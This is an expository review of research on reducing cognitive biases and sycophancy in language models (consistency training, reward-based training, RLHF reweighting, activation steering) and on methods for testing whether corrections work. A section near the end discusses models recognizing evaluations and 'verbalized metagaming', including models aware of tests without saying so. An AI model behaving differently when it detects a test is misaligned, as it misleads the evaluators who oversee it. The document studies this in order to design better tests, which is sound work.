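The main risk of retraining is damage to other skills, because the same weights contribute to many of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, fine-tuned two small Qwen models on examples of correct reasoning despite a misleading claim. The smaller model's accuracy on ordinary two-option questions fell from 84.3 to 52.1 percent, little better than guessing, but the larger model's rose from 77.0 to 82.0 percent.

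People gradually forget what a course taught them, and later training might similarly undo a correction in a model. Gupta and colleagues trained their corrected models for 125 more steps on harmless instructions. The corrected Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement. But the same training also made the original model easier to sway, and after allowing for that, the loss could have been due to chance.

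Training for an unrelated purpose can also change a bias. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. Most did not become more sycophantic, but the influence of a cognitive-bias cue rose by 14.6 percentage points in one version of Olmo3-7B. A developer who has corrected a bias therefore needs to measure it again after any later training.

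### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed a method that needs no correct answers. They tested it on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any biasing text, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a remark to the question in which the user suggests one of the options.
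3. Train the model to give the saved response when it reads the question with the remark.

The researchers picked the suggested option at random so that it would sometimes be right and the model would not simply learn to avoid whatever the user suggested. They trained the model on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to protect its other skills. They gave a control model extra training on its own answers to questions without the remark.

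The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favored it. For "Are you sure?" and position, it shows how often they changed their answer. The test questions came from collections the researchers had not used in training.

| Bias | Before | Control | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
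| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Position of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The bias targeted in training fell by 86 percent. The average of the other eight biases fell by 16 points, but it also fell by 5 points in the control, so about a third of that improvement may have come from extra training of any kind.

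Position bias did not improve more than in the control. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because position bias adds no text that the model can learn to ignore. The method also can't target position bias directly, because the first step needs a version of the question without the bias, and a list of options always has an order.

The model also did not become less sensitive to irrelevant features in general. Its answers varied as much as the control's when the researchers paraphrased a question. Its accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent.

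The saved answer may also be biased, in which case training a model to be consistent with it spreads that answer to more prompts. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### Four versions compared

Later researchers also trained models to respond the same way with and without a cue, but changed what has to match. Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of this training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first matches the written answer, as in Chua and colleagues' work. The second matches the model's activations, and the third matches its attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each part of the text. The fourth uses rewards to match how often the model gives the suggested answer.

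The next table gives the percentage of questions on which a misleading cue made a model switch to the wrong answer it pointed to, counting only questions the model answered correctly without a cue. The cue used in training was a suggested answer, and the figures for untrained cues are averages over five others.

| What has to match | Gemma, trained | Gemma, untrained | Llama, trained | Llama, untrained |
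|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49 | 55 | 56 | 42 |
| Written answer | 12 | 42 | 35 | 42 |
| Activations | 24 | 48 | 24 | 33 |
| Attention | 26 | 49 | 27 | 35 |
| Rate of the suggested answer | 9 | 28 | 4 | 19 |

Every version of the training worked on the trained cue, but transfer to other cues was weaker. The version that matched rates transferred best, though on Gemma part of that apparent transfer came from a bias toward answer D. After this training, Gemma answered D on 54 percent of questions without a cue, and a model that favors D will appear less influenced by cues suggesting A, B or C.

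These results are less encouraging than those for GPT-3.5, but the experiments differ. These models were smaller and answered with a single letter, while Chua and colleagues also trained on written reasoning. Chua and colleagues varied where the user's suggestion appeared in the prompt, whereas Gupta and colleagues always put it first.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, training to match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the cue's influence. Training with the cue in four different places made the written-answer version also work when the cue came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came first.

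### When the correction spreads too widely

The same training also made the models less responsive to correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a cue that named either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. Afterward, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct cues as for wrong ones, so the training had not taught the models to tell good suggestions from bad.

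How harmful this is depends on who makes the suggestion. "I think it's B" is weak evidence from a stranger, but from a specialist it may be stronger evidence than the model's own guess. The training did little to teach the models to distinguish the two, since 80 percent of the suggestions were wrong. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the answer key to correct the training targets whenever the suggestion was right. With this change, correct suggestions kept more of their influence, but so did wrong ones.

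Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by making the cue uninformative. They added claims such as "90% of people choose B" to questions, with the claims correct exactly half the time. The model generated several answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

A correct answer scored 1 point. If the claim was wrong, a correct answer also received a bonus, and following the claim received an equal penalty. If the claim was right, an incorrect answer received a penalty, but a correct answer received no bonus.

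Wang and colleagues argue that the best strategy under these rewards is to ignore the claim. With two options, this is true only if the second penalty is twice the first. If both penalties were 0.5, a correct choice would earn 2 points more than an incorrect one when the claim was wrong (1.5 instead of −0.5), but only 1.5 points more when the claim was right (1 instead of −0.5). A model would then score higher on average by going against the majority, unless it thought the majority's option was more than 57 percent likely to be right.

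If a cue has no influence, accuracy should be the same whether the cue favors the right or the wrong answer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent for these two cases, and the gap between the two cases, before and after training. The position cue favors whichever answer comes first.

| Cue | Favors right answer | Favors wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (trained) | 83.8 → 91.9 | 70.1 → 83.3 | 13.7 → 8.6 |
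| Authority | 82.5 → 87.9 | 73.1 → 75.6 | 9.4 → 12.3 |
| Distraction | 78.8 → 77.5 | 45.9 → 85.0 | 32.9 → −7.5 |
| Position | 93.2 → 90.4 | 47.7 → 40.9 | 45.5 → 49.5 |

The gap for the majority claim shrank, and correct claims did not become less useful. Wang and colleagues also report transfer to authority and distraction. But the gap for authority grew slightly, so the higher accuracy may only mean that the model got better at the questions in general. The large gain on distraction also needs checking, because the untrained model's distraction scores are almost identical on two different sets of questions, even though its accuracy without any cue differs between them by 11 points.

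Training only on wrong claims had a clear drawback. The model kept its original answer more often when the majority was wrong (84.2 percent of the time, up from 63.6) but less often when the majority was right (71.2 percent, down from 90.4). The method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) may carry a similar risk. A teacher model reads the plain question while the student model reads a version in which the user promotes a wrong answer. A student that never sees a correct suggestion could learn to reject all suggestions.

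### Transfer to another dataset

To fine-tune a language model on human preferences, developers train a second model to predict which of two responses raters will choose. The second model then scores the language model's responses, so any bias in the raters can pass to the language model.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of choices that look biased. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias. The choice then gets this weight in training:

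weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 20 percent likely to be biased gets a weight of 0.95, and one that is 80 percent likely gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues simulated raters who preferred the biased response three times out of four. After ordinary training on these preferences, a Mistral model chose the unbiased answer 1.8 percent of the time. With the weights, it did so 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before any training. The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognizes the bias. The weights improved results by more than 80 points for 21 biases that the judge recognized with over 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for four biases on which the judge was close to guessing.

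To test transfer, the researchers trained a model on only 205 questions covering eight biases, then gave it 100 anchoring questions from a different collection. It answered 44.3 percent correctly, compared with 37.7 percent for the untrained model. The gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and both scores are below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two options. Some of the gain may have come from practice with two-option questions, which the untrained model did not get.

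*Debias It Yourself* found that training transferred between kinds of social stereotype. Its training examples worked through a biased statement in steps, such as recognizing the stereotype, reflecting on why it may be wrong and replacing it. Training on gender alone also reduced bias about other characteristics, by up to 14.8 percent. Stereotypes about gender and religion both attribute a trait to a person because of a group, so this transfer is less surprising than transfer from anchoring to framing would be. Training by itself brought only modest gains.

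### Learning to update like a Bayesian

Another approach is to train a model on a general method of reasoning, in the hope that this prevents errors such as base-rate neglect. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

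A simple program can solve this task with Bayes' rule by assigning a probability to every possible set of preferences and updating those probabilities after each choice. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another copy to recommend the flight the user wanted.

Imitating a fallible program works better than learning from the true answers. Suppose a user has just chosen a flight that was both the cheapest and the one with the fewest stops, so nobody can tell yet which feature mattered. If the next round offers a cheap flight with two stops and an expensive direct one, the true answer will be the cheap flight for some users and the direct one for others. The program's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, so imitating it teaches a model more consistently how to use that evidence.

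Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the resulting Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). The model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model trained on true answers and about a third for the original model. When the model trained on recommendations disagreed with the program, it tended to favor the program's second choice over its third.

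The researchers then tried to read the program's probabilities from the models' activations, and could do so more accurately with the model trained to imitate the program. Transferring that model's internal estimates into the other model improved its recommendations, though not to the level of the imitating model's. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model tracks preferences as well as which flight it names.

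These tests used only the flight task. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) reports that the training by Qiu and colleagues also improved updating in a shopping task. Shopping is a new domain, but the task is still about what a customer wants. Results from the two tasks don't show whether such a model would weigh base rates properly in a medical question.

### Steering instead of retraining

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the activations instead. In their *CogBias* study, Huang and colleagues first wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one encouraged a rule of thumb and the other discouraged it. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference, v. To steer the model, they subtracted a multiple of this difference from its activations h:

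new activations = h − αv

A larger α steers more strongly, and setting it to zero restores the original behavior.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations which kind of prompt the model has read. Their first probes were more than 99 percent accurate but had only learned to detect whether the prompt contained a debiasing instruction. With the matched prompts, accuracy still averaged 97.8 percent, but the two kinds of prompt gave opposite advice, so the probes may have detected the advice rather than a biased state. A probe trained on one model was no better than chance on another.

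Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but it also lowered their scores on 25 tests of other abilities. Llama's average score fell by less than 1 point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when it was steered against judgment biases, by 10.8 when it was steered against biases in processing information, and by about 1 point or less for the social and opinion questions.

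Random directions, used as a control, also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture something broad about bias, but the effect of random directions suggests a simpler explanation, that disturbing the activations disrupts many of the model's tendencies, including biased ones. The researchers also picked the best of 93 combinations of strength and layer using 100 examples per family, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new examples.

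### Whether biases come from pretraining

If ordinary fine-tuning caused most biases, developers could prevent them by choosing better fine-tuning examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether it does by swapping the examples between two models. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own original instruction examples and on the other's, repeated each combination three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases.

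Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning examples. The random settings made only a small difference. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so the experiment does not establish that human text is the source. Fine-tuning also had some influence. The certainty effect, a tendency to give sure outcomes too much weight, was scored from −1 to 1, with positive scores meaning a human-like bias. Fine-tuning moved T5's score from 0.09 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0 to −0.13. OLMo's change fits Kraishan's suggestion that later training can reverse a human bias.

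Fine-tuning may still reduce a bias that begins in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues swapped ordinary instruction examples that weren't designed to reduce bias, whereas consistency training targets a bias directly. But a company choosing a model to adapt should measure the pretrained model's biases, since fine-tuning on different general instructions is unlikely to change them much.

How completely training removes a bias may depend on where the bias comes from. Earlier work by Gupta and colleagues found that a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, bring a suggested answer to the point where the model makes its choice, and that they already do this after pretraining. In models that had undergone consistency training, the researchers reset these heads to the values they had without the suggestion. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the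 remaining errors, compared with at most 12 percent for random heads. The training had weakened the suggestion's effect, but the same heads still carried it through the model.

### Comparison with the human predictions

The human research suggested that feedback on a learner's own answers would work better than explanation. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, since they trained the same models either by rewarding their own answers or by having them imitate written examples. When the majority was wrong, Qwen3-4B kept its original answer 80.0 percent of the time after reward training and 68.8 percent after imitation training. In samples of their reasoning, the imitation-trained model used phrases about thinking independently in 89 percent of responses, but relevant knowledge in only 12 percent. For the reward-trained model, the figures were 72 and 87 percent. Similarly, people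 who watched Morewedge and colleagues' video could name biases better than those who played the game, but their bias fell less. The written examples were demonstrations, though, so a comparison with text that explains the bias is still missing.

Changing the format was expected to weaken the effect of training only slightly, and this may be true for the format of the answer. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 only on answers without reasoning, its bias in reasoned answers still fell by 30 percent on the untrained biases, compared with 37 percent when the training included reasoning. But moving the same sentence to the end of a question could undo most of the training's effect, a result that human research gave no reason to expect. Variety in the examples seems to help, since the reduction on untrained biases was 20 percent when Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the user's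 suggestion instead of many.

Training transferred to new domains better than predicted. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the models improved on questions about biology, computer science, economics and health. Transfer may have been easier here because a claim about what most people choose looks the same in every subject, unlike a base-rate problem.

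The prediction that training on one bias rarely reduces another was too pessimistic for suggestions and similar cues, most of which point to a particular answer. Even among these cues, training on one can make a model more susceptible to another. After Gupta and colleagues trained Llama to match its written answers, an argument for a wrong option swayed it on 74 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, up from 51 percent. None of these studies trained a model on anchoring alone and then measured framing effects or base-rate neglect, which would be a much stricter test of transfer.

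## Testing whether a correction worked

A bias score can fall after training even if the training did nothing useful. The learner may have practiced on the test, recognized the questions, guessed what the researcher hoped to see, or given up a rule of thumb that usually works. Psychologists developed controls for these problems, and most of the controls work for language models with small changes. Some are easier to apply to models, because researchers can run every version of a test on the same weights without the model remembering the other versions.

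### Controls from human research

| Control in human studies | False conclusion it prevents | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before training | The training worked, when the trained group was less biased all along | Run the original model on the same items |
| Untreated or placebo group | The lesson worked, when practice or attention did | Fine-tune a second copy on an equal amount of ordinary text, or add a neutral instruction of equal length |
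| New items after training | People learned a skill, when they memorized answers | Keep some items, wordings and entire biases out of training |
| Delayed follow-up | The effect lasts, when it fades within days | Retest after later training, or late in a long conversation |
| Unannounced test in another setting | Everyday judgment improved, when people were only careful during a test | Put the biasing feature in an ordinary task with no sign of a test |
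| Items on which the rule of thumb is right | The bias is gone, when people dropped a useful rule | Include anchors and suggestions that deserve some weight |

Few human studies use all six. Korteling and colleagues note that most studies test people right after training, on the same type of task they trained on. Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments on training, warnings and feedback, of which 23 took place in a laboratory and five in the field.

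A pretest can mislead researchers if they also use it to choose whom to train. People with the worst scores on one test were partly unlucky, so they tend to do better on the next one even without training. The same thing happens if a developer samples a few answers to each question, picks the questions with the most biased answers, and tests the corrected model on those. Running the original model on the same questions again shows how much of the improvement was luck.

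A placebo should resemble the real treatment in everything except the part that is supposed to work. The control model in Chua and colleagues' consistency training is a good example. If the researchers had compared the corrected model only with the untouched one, they would have attributed to the correction any improvement that extra training alone can bring.

Testing too early can hide a benefit as well as exaggerate one. In one experiment that Korteling and colleagues describe, people who played a debiasing game twice did no better right after training than people who played it once, but they did better after 12 weeks.

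Waiting 12 weeks to retest a language model is pointless if its weights are fixed, so the equivalent is to retest it after each round of later training. A correction in the prompt could also weaken as a long conversation adds thousands of words after it. Testers could check for this by asking the same biased question after one exchange and again after 50, then comparing the answers.

### A worked example of overcorrection

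Suppose developers train a model to resist anchors. They test it on 100 questions with an irrelevant anchor, such as a random number, and on 100 with an informative one, such as a figure from a reliable survey. The table shows how many times the anchor clearly moved the model's estimate.

| | Irrelevant anchors followed | Informative anchors followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 80 | 20 |
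| After training | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Developers who tested only irrelevant anchors would report that bias fell by 40 points. But the model also became 50 points less likely to follow informative anchors, and the gap between how often it followed informative and irrelevant anchors shrank by half, from 20 points to 10. If ignoring an irrelevant anchor and following an informative one both count as correct, the model was right in 120 of 200 cases before training (40 + 80) and 110 afterward (80 + 30).

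Whether this training is worthwhile depends on which anchors the model will meet. If a share q of them is informative, then:

share correct before = 0.4(1 − q) + 0.8q

share correct after = 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q

The two are equal when q is 4/9, or about 44 percent. The training helps below that value and does harm above it. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but ignoring a correct lab result could be much worse than being swayed a little by a stray number.

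The model became worse at telling good anchors from bad ones, as well as more reluctant to follow anchors in general. The smaller gap between the two rates doesn't show this by itself, because the gap can shrink simply because both rates are lower, but comparing odds does. The odds of following an irrelevant anchor fell from 60:40 to 20:80, which is a sixth of what they were. If the model had become equally reluctant to follow every anchor, its odds of following an informative one would also have fallen to a sixth, from 80:20 to 40:60. It would then have followed 40 in 100 informative anchors, but it followed only 30. A successful correction would have left the rates closer to 20 in 100 for irrelevant anchors and 80 in 100 for informative ones.

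Similarly, the models that Gupta and colleagues trained to resist suggestions became less responsive to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. The researchers could see this only because they tested both kinds.

### Textbook problems and edited versions

A test is contaminated if its questions, or discussions of them, were in the model's training text. Contamination can hide a bias, and it can also make a useful correction appear to fail because there is nothing left for it to improve on the test.

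In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities, not text, for other software to use. In October 2026, they gave it a well-known conjunction problem and an edited version. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times. It answered the edited version wrongly all 500 times, giving the correct option a probability of less than 3 percent.

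Imperatrice and colleagues point out that the result doesn't establish memorization, though it is an obvious explanation, because the edit may have made the wrong answer more tempting. They wrote 30 more conjunction problems. Jev always got eleven of them right and always got nine wrong, so it could solve some problems it had probably never seen. It also solved all three of their adapted puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test every time.

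Their framing results show that a test can also miss a bias by measuring only choices. In the original problem, Jev picked the certain option in 100 percent of responses when the outcomes were described as gains and 97 percent when they were described as losses, but the probability it gave the risky option was 34 points higher with losses. In the edited problem, describing the outcomes as losses did not change its choices at all and lowered that probability by 11 points. Someone who looked only at choices would conclude that Jev was almost immune to framing. Looking only at probabilities in the original problem would also mislead, because they suggest that Jev had the human bias, and the effect was reversed in the edited problem.

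In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 famous puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles."

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

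All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79 to 18 percent correct, and OpenAI's o3, the least affected, from 88 to 74 percent. To check whether the familiar text caused the drop, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting, such as soccer fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those 64 for four of the models.

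| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model tested did better in the new setting, which is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. It probably did not cause all of them, because o1 still scored well below its result on the hard originals. Language models also wrote the first drafts of the new versions, which may have made them clearer. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the percentages matter less today than the method.

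A correct final answer can also hide the problem. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but its solution reused an argument from the original puzzle and left out the fact that the two equal groups could simply pair off.

Unpuzzles, which are familiar puzzles changed to remove the trap, can be used to test for overcorrection. In the bat-and-ball problem, the tempting answer is 10 cents and the right one is 5. If the question instead says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, the ball does cost 10 cents. A model that has learned to reject the obvious answer, or to say "5 cents" whenever it reads about a bat and a ball, will get this wrong. A thorough test would therefore include three versions of each problem: the famous one, a new one with the same trap, and a new one without the trap. A correction that helps only with the famous version has taught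 the model little beyond that version, and one that lowers scores when there is no trap has overcorrected.

### Counting items instead of calls

Asking a model the same question 500 times gives a precise estimate of how it answers that question, but almost no information about how it answers others. Imperatrice and colleagues make this point about their own study, and their 30 extra conjunction problems show how much it matters.

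Jev gave 15,000 answers to those problems, and 54 percent were wrong. If each answer were independent evidence about conjunction problems in general, the margin of error would be 0.8 percentage points. But Jev answered 20 of the 30 problems the same way every time, so its later answers to them added no information. If the unit of analysis is the problem instead of the answer, the margin of error is at least 16 points. For predicting Jev's performance on a new conjunction problem, the 15,000 answers provide no more information than about 40 independent ones.

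The same study's anchoring result has a similar limit. Jev was given the sum of two dice before the description of a shoplifting case. It recommended a sentence 0.30 months longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.32. That interval is very narrow, but all 5,500 answers were about the same case, so a different case might give a much larger effect or none.

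Kraishan made 12,350 model calls but treated the 30 items as the independent units, with only five for each bias. The instruction Kraishan tested reduced anchoring on all five items, but chance alone would move all five in the same direction one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time. With five items, a test that only counts directions therefore cannot reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold, however many times the researcher calls the model.

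The overcorrection example needs more items too. With 100 questions of each kind, the 40-point fall in irrelevant anchoring has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is clearly real. The change in the gap, from 20 points to 10, has a margin of about 17 points and could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a change of that size would take roughly 600 questions of each kind, or fewer if the model tends to follow the same anchors before and after training. A small study can therefore detect the fall in irrelevant anchoring but miss the overcorrection that came with it.

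### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, materials and analysis plan before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. The temptation to do this is stronger with models than with people, because a new experiment may take only minutes and cost a few dollars.

Suppose a developer tries 20 debiasing prompts that all do nothing, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the developer reports only that prompt, readers can't tell it from a real success. The simplest protection is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and then test it once on another.

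A good plan also covers small decisions that can change the result. In Kraishan's study, 7.2 percent of one Qwen model's responses gave a quantity, such as a percentage, when the prompt asked for an option number. Most of these were on the anchoring questions. A researcher could discard such answers, convert them to the nearest option or ask again, and each choice might give a different anchoring score. Vaccaro got a wide range of anchoring indexes from different set-ups, which shows how much such choices can affect the score.

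Kraishan settled the research questions and drew the 30 items at random before making any experimental calls. Jhang went further by deciding in advance how large an effect had to be to matter. This made it possible to conclude that an effect was real but too small to matter, which a test of statistical significance alone cannot show.

### Models that recognize a test

People in experiments often guess what the researcher wants to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just taken a course on anchoring can easily tell what the test is for when asked to estimate something right after seeing a random number. Sellier and colleagues avoided this by hiding their test in a different course.

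Language models can also recognize tests, which *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares to demand effects in human experiments. The study gave a long series of questions to models playing different characters. One character, whose instructions made it wary of exploitation, called the series a "lightning round" and later speculated that someone was checking whether its advice stayed consistent. All the questions were in one conversation, and the characters showed more awareness of being tested as it went on. The study asked each character each question only once, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it. A tester can easily address the problem by putting each question in its own conversation. The study also suggests measuring awareness separately for each set-up, because a character's instructions may affect it.

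*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites research in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they recognized a personality test. Similarly, a correction might seem to have worked because the model recognizes the bias test, even though the bias returns in ordinary use.

A model can also look unbiased because the test does not engage its bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was above a certain number or, in another version, below it. Most models leaned toward the answer that helped the good cause. But the researchers note that a model that shows no bias in their tests may just have no preference about which cause gets the money. A tester should therefore first confirm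 that the original model is biased on the chosen items, because otherwise an unbiased result after the correction would not show that the correction worked.

Models may be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade or reward it. The card also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that the older model was often aware of tests without mentioning it. If so, counting mentions of tests will underestimate how often a model recognizes one.

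A developer could check whether a correction works outside obvious tests by running the original and corrected models on two sets of prompts. One set would resemble a psychology experiment, and the other would put the same anchors or suggestions into ordinary work, such as an email thread about a budget. If bias falls equally in both sets, the improvement probably doesn't depend on the model detecting a test. If bias falls only in the set that resembles an experiment, the correction may do nothing for users.

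A warning in the prompt complicates this comparison because it may lead the model to treat the question as a test. If users' prompts will also include the warning, the model may answer them just as carefully, so the result can still hold. The result is misleading only when the cue is something absent from ordinary use, such as a list of 30 similar questions.

### The same reasoner in every condition

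Researchers who study people have to choose between two imperfect designs. If different people see the two versions of a question, some of the difference in their answers comes from differences between the people. If the same people see both, the first version affects how they answer the second. Similarly, taking a pretest can change how people do on the next test.

The same language model can answer in every condition without being affected by earlier trials, as long as the researcher turns off memory features. The researcher can therefore give one model both versions of the disease problem, with and without a warning, in every order. The posttest can also reuse the pretest's questions, which people would remember, provided the questions were not in the training data.

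Developers who keep a model's original weights can test them to see how the model would have done without training. In a human study, researchers can use an untrained control group to estimate how the trained people would have scored on average, but not how any one of them would have scored.

These advantages depend on the weights staying the same. A company may change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. Imperatrice and colleagues collected answers to their original and edited problems in separate runs, and acknowledge that they cannot rule out a change in the service between runs. Mixing the two sets of problems in random order would spread any such change evenly across both.

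Testing a prompt in 100 conversations with one model is more like testing one person 100 times than running a trial with 100 people, because the results only show how the prompt affects that model. To learn whether a prompt works for models in general, researchers need to try it on many of them, preferably from different developers. For fine-tuning, they also need to repeat the training from different random starting conditions, as Itzhak and colleagues did three times for each combination, because a single successful result may be due to the order of the training examples.
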